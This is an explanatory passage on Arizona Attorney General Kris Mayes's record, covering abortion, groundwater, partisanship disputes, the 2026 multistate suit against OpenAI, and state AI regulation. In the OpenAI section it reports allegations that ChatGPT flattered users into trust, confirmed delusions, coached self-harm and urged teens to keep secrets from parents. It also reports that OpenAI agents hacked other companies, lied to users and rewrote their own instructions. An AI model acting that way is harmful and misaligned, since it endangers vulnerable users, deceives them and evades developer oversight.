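In *Attorney General Mayes Safeguards $1.5 Billion in Federal Funds for Arizona*, from September 2025, the Arizona Attorney General's Office credited the first 25 suits with protecting $1.5 billion, more than $1 billion of it through a single case about a general freeze on federal funding. The office also said the cases were still going on, so Arizona kept receiving the money while judges considered the suits but could still lose some of it. Arizona sued as part of a coalition and might have received some of the money without joining.

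### Declining to defend the abortion ban

The Attorney General normally defends Arizona's laws in court, but Mayes has declined to defend some of them. The most important was an 1864 law that banned abortion except to save the woman's life. After the U.S. Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion in 2022, her predecessor, Mark Brnovich, asked the Arizona courts to let the state enforce the ban again. Mayes reversed the state's position, arguing that doctors could follow a newer law that allowed abortion until 15 weeks of pregnancy.

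A county attorney and an anti-abortion doctor defended the ban in her place, and in April 2024 the Arizona Supreme Court ruled 4–2 in their favor. Mayes said she would not prosecute any doctor or woman under it. She also persuaded the court to delay enforcement, which gave the legislature's repeal time to take effect before the ban did. That November, voters approved a constitutional amendment protecting abortion rights, which she had supported.

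Petersen told voters that he had set up a "mini Solicitor General's office" in the Senate to defend laws that Mayes would not. The abortion case gives some support to his complaint, because the Arizona Supreme Court upheld a ban that Mayes had argued against. But others defended the ban, and the legislature and the voters soon rejected it.

### Groundwater and utility bills

In December 2024 Mayes sued Fondomonte, a Saudi-owned company that grows alfalfa in western Arizona to feed dairy cattle in Saudi Arabia. Most of rural Arizona has no limit on how much groundwater a landowner can pump, so she relied on the state's public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms the health or property of a whole community. She alleged that Fondomonte's pumping was drying up its neighbors' wells and making the land sink, and she asked for an order against excessive pumping and a fund to repair the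 damage. Fondomonte called the allegations unfounded.

The suit asks a judge to decide how much pumping is too much, which the legislature has not done. Mayes told the Arizona magazine 5enses (2026) that the legislature had done nothing to protect the state's water. Her campaign featured the suit in an ad about the results she had delivered, although filing a suit is not itself a result. *Attorney General Kris Mayes runs for reelection* (Murray, 2026) lists protecting the water supply among her goals for a second term, along with fighting drug trafficking and price fixing.

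Mayes no longer votes on utility prices, so she has to persuade the Commission instead. She has opposed the increases that the two large electric companies wanted, and in March 2026 she asked the Commission to rehear a case in which it had approved water and sewer rate increases that the Arizona Attorney General's Office (2026) called "dramatic."

### The charge of partisanship

Republicans' main complaint is that Mayes uses the office against her political opponents. Kelli Ward, who chaired the state party in 2020 and is one of the 18 people charged in the electors case, said that Mayes "wants to keep persecuting her political opponents". Giuliani's lawyer said Mayes had brought the case to punish Republicans for exercising their constitutional rights.

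Republican legislators were already angry about another election case, in which Mayes obtained indictments of two Cochise County supervisors who had delayed the county's results in 2022. The case ended in plea deals. The legislators investigated her office, but nothing came of it, according to 5enses.

Mayes replied in her office's *Attorney General Mayes Issues Statement Following Fake Electors Hearing* that the electors indictments "were not politically motivated". She said that experienced investigators had done the work and an independent grand jury had brought the charges. Myers's ruling weakens this defense. The jurors were independent, but they depended on her prosecutors to show them the law, and Myers found that the prosecutors had left out something important.

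A stronger example for her critics is an investigation she opened four days before the 2024 presidential election. At a rally in Arizona, Trump had imagined Liz Cheney, a former Republican congresswoman, with "nine barrels shooting at her". Mayes looked into whether this was a criminal death threat but never charged him. Trump had gone on to mock "war hawks" who sit safely in Washington, so he was more likely saying that Cheney would not want to fight in the wars she supported.

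The federal suits also follow party lines. Arizona Agenda reported that Mayes filed the first 12 of them with a coalition of 23 Democratic attorneys general, and that she was telling people the country was "in the middle of a coup". In Stone's *Arizona AG Kris Mayes said she isn’t done filing lawsuits against Trump*, she answers, "I'll stop suing Donald Trump when he stops violating the Constitution."

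Republicans also set a precedent for her lawsuits. In 2015 Republican lawmakers and a Republican governor gave Brnovich $1 million to start a unit to protect the state against federal overreach, and Mayes now uses that unit against Trump. When only Democrats join a suit, that is some evidence of why they filed it, but judges still have to decide whether they are right. The Supreme Court ruled in their favor in the tariff case.

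Petersen escalated the dispute during the campaign, after Mayes and Fontes had asked whether anyone had shared sensitive voter information from the state Senate's review of the 2020 election. In April 2026 he referred them to the U.S. Justice Department for possible obstruction of justice and witness tampering, according to Democracy Docket's *Warren Petersen, who aided Trump’s 2020 election probe, secures Arizona GOP attorney*. Mayes responded in the Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Issues Statement on Warren Petersen's Referral to the US* that Petersen was still an "election denier" and had failed to protect voters' privacy.

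## Artificial intelligence: chatbots, deepfakes and the right of states to regulate

On October 14, 2026, three weeks before voters re-elected her, Mayes sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Her office announced the case in *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. Seven other states sued the same day: Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia.

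Each state filed in its own courts, Arizona in Maricopa County Superior Court, but the eight share the same lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The other seven attorneys general are all Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Party loyalty therefore can't explain this suit, though it might explain some of Mayes's suits against the Trump administration.

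### What the states allege

The states say OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with users and imitate compassion so that they would trust it and keep talking. A chatbot that tends to agree can confirm a user's delusion, such as a belief that the neighbors are plotting against him. The states also allege in their complaints that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and coached users, some of them teenagers, to harm themselves or others.

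According to reporters, Arizona in particular alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and at times discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities the same things (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). If true, this would weaken a common defense of products for teenagers, that parents can supervise their use.

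The suits also cover AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, in an incident discovered in July 2026. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports the states' claims that OpenAI's agents also broke into other companies' systems, lied to users and wrote themselves new instructions. Idaho's complaint goes furthest, warning of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". The reporting does not attribute that phrase to Mayes.

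### Why a safety claim could be consumer fraud

Mayes did not need an Arizona statute that mentions chatbots to bring this case. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, the core claim in all eight suits is that OpenAI broke state laws against unfair and deceptive practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing.

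In Arizona that law is the Consumer Fraud Act, under which the state can win without showing that an advertisement misled or injured anyone. A family that sues over a suicide has to prove that ChatGPT helped cause it, and OpenAI can point to other problems in the person's life. For her fraud claim, Mayes mainly has to prove that OpenAI said something false about its product or hid something important.

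The case therefore depends on what OpenAI told the public. Bernard and Hendrix list several statements and measures that the complaints call a façade:

- claims that ChatGPT is safe, and that it is "trustworthy and reliable";
- an age rating of 12+ or 13+ for the app;
- a pledge to put a larger share of the company's computing power into safety research;
- OpenAI's status as a nonprofit, which it has largely abandoned.

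Some of these statements are better evidence than others. OpenAI can argue that "trustworthy" is ordinary sales talk, which courts often excuse because no reasonable buyer takes it as a factual promise. The age rating is more specific, and parents may rely on it when they decide whether to allow the app. The pledge about computing power should be the easiest to check against OpenAI's records. But the Act covers statements made in connection with a sale or advertisement, and OpenAI could argue that a research pledge wasn't made in connection with either.

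Mayes could also argue that OpenAI concealed what it knew. The complaints cite whistleblowers and other insiders whose accounts suggest that the company knew of the dangers. But this claim would require evidence that OpenAI meant people to rely on the omission.

The states also allege that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health, according to *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Reuters. For this claim, Mayes would have to show actual harm, as in her groundwater suit against Fondomonte. That would raise much of the dispute over cause and effect that the fraud claim avoids.

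### What the states want from the courts

As a group, the states want court orders changing how ChatGPT works, along with civil penalties and damages. Idaho is asking for fines of $5,000 per violation, Iowa for up to $40,000 and Nebraska for $50,000 under a law on digital services for minors, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026). Arizona's maximum is $10,000.

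Some of the demands would also apply to OpenAI's research. Idaho wants to ban testing advanced models outside secure environments, with independent checks, and to require OpenAI to report incidents in which a system escapes its controls. Iowa wants new tests suspended until outside experts verify the safeguards. Stanciuc writes that the states also want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it meets safety conditions. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) attributes that demand to only some of the suits, so Arizona may not be making it.

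A judge would probably find such an order harder to justify than one requiring a change to ChatGPT. The Consumer Fraud Act is about selling and advertising, and a company is not yet selling a model it is still testing. The state could reply that OpenAI's claims about careful testing are part of its advertising. Even then, the simplest remedy would be to make the company stop making those claims.

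### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI says it has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, but concedes that "no system can be perfect". ChatGPT is meant for people aged 13 and over, and those under 18 need a parent's permission. The company offers parental controls and reminders to take a break. In August 2026, two months before the suits, it introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards around subjects such as suicide and sex.

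Fortune notes that all the allegations may concern events before that August release. If so, a judge might see less need to order changes to ChatGPT now. But better safeguards would not rule out fines for earlier deception, and the states doubt that the current version is any safer. Common Sense Media, a group that rates technology for families, said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. It urged OpenAI to limit the chatbot to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product.

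The company also says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that they spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. These figures suggest that most teenage use is harmless, but the states are mainly worried about a vulnerable minority, and the average doesn't show how much that minority uses ChatGPT. If 99 teenagers in 100 used it for 10 minutes a day and the last one used it for five hours, the average would still be only about 13 minutes.

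OpenAI said of the agents that it was reviewing "misaligned models", meaning ones that act against their developers' or users' intentions, and that it had found nothing close to the July incident.

### Where the case could go

Florida sued OpenAI in June, four months before Arizona, and that case gives some idea of what Mayes can expect. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*, Florida wants a court to declare ChatGPT and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a public nuisance, and the company is trying to keep the case away from a state jury. A dispute over where to hold the trial can delay arguments about the chatbots themselves by months.

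More states have joined in. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman under its consumer protection laws, as Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports. California followed in November, accusing the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

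The obvious model for the states suing OpenAI is the states' litigation against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children, ending a trial and resolving claims by nearly every state. But 42 attorneys general joined that litigation in 2023, so the states suing OpenAI have less combined bargaining power unless many others join them.

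### Grok and Arizona's deepfake laws

Nine months earlier, in January 2026, Mayes had opened an investigation into another chatbot, Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the start of the year, users of the social network X were asking Grok to alter photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed or nearly so. Some of the pictures showed children. X said in January that it had blocked Grok's account on the network from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

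An investigation under the Consumer Fraud Act lets her office demand documents and testimony before it decides whether to sue. The Grok case differs from the OpenAI suit because most people harmed by the images were in photographs that somebody else uploaded. They were not customers whom xAI had misled about its product, so a law about deceiving buyers does not fit their injury very well.

Arizona also has newer laws on deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings made or altered by AI to appear to show a real person. The legislature passed HB 2394 in 2024, mainly with elections in mind. It lets a candidate or any other Arizona resident ask a judge to declare a recording fake. Its sponsor, Republican representative Alexander Kolodin, had ChatGPT write part of the bill's definition of a deepfake.

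A ban on political deepfakes could conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. A declaration may be a weaker remedy, but it lets a candidate show voters a judge's ruling without the state censoring anyone. The law reserves stronger remedies for narrower cases, such as sexual images. The person depicted has to bring the suit, so Mayes has little part in enforcing the law.

Two laws from 2025 let prosecutors bring more cases. HB 2678 covers sexual images of children made with AI, and SB 1295 covers faked voice recordings used for fraud, such as a call imitating a relative who urgently needs money. County attorneys can bring these cases, and so can Mayes when the conduct crosses county lines, as it often does when material spreads online.

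### Who should make the rules

In her public statements about AI, Mayes has named lost jobs, water use, fraud and exploitation as harms. Her existing powers are best suited to dealing with fraud and exploitation. She has no general authority over layoffs and little over water use.

Much of Mayes's record on who should regulate AI consists of multistate letters. Attorneys general negotiate the wording together, so her signature shows that she agreed with the general position but not that she would have chosen the same words. In September 2023, the attorneys general of all 50 states asked Congress to set up an expert commission on how AI can be used to exploit children, and to ensure that laws against child sexual abuse material cover AI-generated images.

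She also signed an August 2025 letter from 44 attorneys general to AI companies. Reuters had just reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it," the attorneys general warned. OpenAI, which Mayes sued fourteen months later, was among the recipients.

The biggest dispute was over the AI moratorium, a proposed federal ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year version into a large budget bill. Supporters argued that AI products cross state lines and that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow, especially for small companies. They also feared that the strictest state would in effect set the rules for everyone, and that the burden of complying would help China catch up.

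Mayes and 39 other attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. They argued that it would wipe out state protections, including laws on deepfakes and sexual images, when Congress had put nothing in their place. Mayes had made a similar complaint in 2010, that energy law was lagging behind technology. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

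The attorneys general had the better argument about that bill, because it would have removed many state rules without replacing them. The case in their letter is weaker against a strong national law. Congress could set a minimum that states may exceed, as it does with the minimum wage, which Arizona sets above the federal level. This would protect people in states that do nothing, but companies would still face different rules in different states unless Congress stopped states from going further.

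The moratorium might not have prevented the OpenAI suit. The House text exempted general laws that treat AI like comparable products, and the Consumer Fraud Act is such a law. The moratorium would have been more likely to block Arizona's 2024 law on digital impersonation.

The dispute continued after the Senate vote. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In May 2026 Mayes opposed the KIDS Act, a federal bill on children's online safety that would override some state laws. OpenAI responded to the October suits by calling for policies that apply to "the entire AI industry — not just one company". If Mayes wins, the court's orders will bind only OpenAI, and its competitors will have to judge whether their own safety claims could get them sued in Arizona.
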